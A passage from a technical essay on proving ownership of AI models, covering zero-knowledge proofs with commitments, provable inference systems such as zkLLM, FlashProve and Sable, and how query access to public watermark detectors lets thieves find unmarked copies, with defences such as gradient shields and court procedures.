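More seriously, Sheybani and colleagues assume that the prover follows the protocol honestly. A false claimant could pick any secret matrix, use it to extract bits from someone else's model, and present those bits as the message. The proof would be valid, because it shows only that the prover knows *some* key that works. It would also hide the suspicious key from the court.

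A commitment can fill this gap. The owner would prove a longer statement:

"I know K and r such that H(K, r) = c, and the check with key K passes on this model."

Here c is the hash that the owner published before release, and r is a random number that prevents anyone from testing guesses at K. The verifier can then be sure, without seeing the key, that it existed before the release. Registering many keys would still work, so the verifier would need the same limit on registrations as before.

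### Proofs for large language models

ZKROWNN's networks are tiny compared with a language model. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), written in part by two of the same designers, says only that ZKROWNN's methods "can potentially be extended" to that scale. It also describes RoSeMary, a related system that *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) presents in full. RoSeMary proves that a piece of code carries a model owner's hidden signature, and it takes about 120 milliseconds to verify a snippet. Like *PVMark*, it checks for a mark in the model's output, so neither system shows who owns a stolen file of weights.

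Proofs of inference have advanced much faster. They show that a particular model produced a particular answer, which requires the prover to express the whole model as equations. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) review these systems in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* and conclude that generating proofs is the bottleneck, while verifying them takes little computation. An early system, zkLLM, needed nearly 15 minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on the smaller Llama-2-7B.

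*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) presents FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights, and keeps the weights hidden. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival method, gives the time FlashProve takes for a single prompt. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system, which can prove a whole reply but is not zero-knowledge.

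| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 59 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 18.8 MB | 21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |

These times suggest that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to proving ownership of a language model. An owner might have 24 secret prompts, each with a one-token reply. According to Solberg, FlashProve processes batches of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second, so a batch takes less than four minutes, which would be negligible in a lawsuit.

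The systems would still need adapting, because they are designed to hide the weights from a customer who already knows the prompt and the reply, whereas an owner proving a theft has to hide the prompt and reply, and the court may already have the weights. Both FlashProve and Sable also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version matches the original's choice of next token 86.3 per cent of the time on ordinary text. A strongly trained fingerprint would probably survive the conversion, but the owner would have to test that.

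Proofs of inference could also help if a court ordered a host to commit to its model and prove that its answers to the owner's triggers came from that model. The host could no longer filter or replace the answers, and it would not have to hand over its weights. The host would still see the triggers, so the owner would use up part of the secret.

### Detectors that anyone can query

A zero-knowledge proof hides the key during a single ownership check, but an adversary still learns something from the yes-or-no result. With repeated checks, they can test one change to the model after another.

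More detailed answers reveal more. If a public detector for Uchida and colleagues' scheme returned the weighted sums of the layer's 576 numbers, and not just the bits, a thief could recover the entire secret matrix with 577 queries. The thief would submit the stolen model once unchanged, then once for each number with only that number changed. A detector that answers only yes or no reveals at most one bit of information per query, so recovering the matrix would take far more queries.

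A thief can find an unmarked copy without the matrix, though. Suppose they have prepared ten altered copies, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of having lost the mark. If they can check all ten, they have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding an unmarked one, and they will know which it is. Without the detector, they would have to release one at random, with only a 10 per cent chance that it is unmarked. A limit of ten queries therefore protects the mark rather poorly, even though it protects the key well.

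*MeMark* includes one test of an adversary who changed the timing of the network's input signals and could see the watermark's score after every attempt. The adversary flipped none of the internal bits with 50,000 queries, but a quarter of them with 200,000. On a 16-bit message, that would leave 12 matching bits, which an unrelated model would reach or exceed about 4 per cent of the time. In Gesny and Giboulot's comparison of image watermarks, two of the three schemes did badly against attackers with only 2,000 queries, so no single query limit is safe for every scheme.

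Owners can also make the answers less useful to a thief. Adding new random noise to each answer is a weak defence, because a thief can repeat a query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise by a factor of ten. To prevent this, the detector would have to add the same noise every time it checks the same model.

An, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder Gradient Shields*, designed a more selective kind of noise for marks in generated images. Their attacker trains a network R to clean a marked image Y by minimising

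β₁‖D(R(Y)) − W₀‖² + β₂‖R(Y) − Y‖².

D is the owner's detector, which returns a small picture containing the mark if the image is marked and a blank picture, W₀, if it isn't. The first term rewards R for erasing the mark, the second rewards it for leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and the βs weight the two terms. To improve R, the attacker needs to know how D's output changes when the image changes slightly, and can estimate this by querying D.

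The defence alters D's answers so that these estimates point in the wrong direction or become too small to use, while the returned picture still looks right to an honest user. It stopped the attack in every test, even though An and colleagues gave the attacker the exact rates of change instead of estimates. They acknowledge that an attacker might notice the distortion and try to correct for it. The defence may not carry over to detectors that read weights, since these detectors return a few bits instead of a picture.

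The simplest precaution is to offer no public detector. Few people other than the owner and a court have a good reason to check whether a file of weights carries a particular company's mark, whereas a service that labels machine-written text has to answer many strangers. Litigation can still unintentionally give a defendant the use of a detector. The defendant may reasonably ask to run the check on other models to see whether it gives false alarms, and could slip in altered copies of the stolen one. The court can let its own expert choose the test models and tell the defendant only how many passed.
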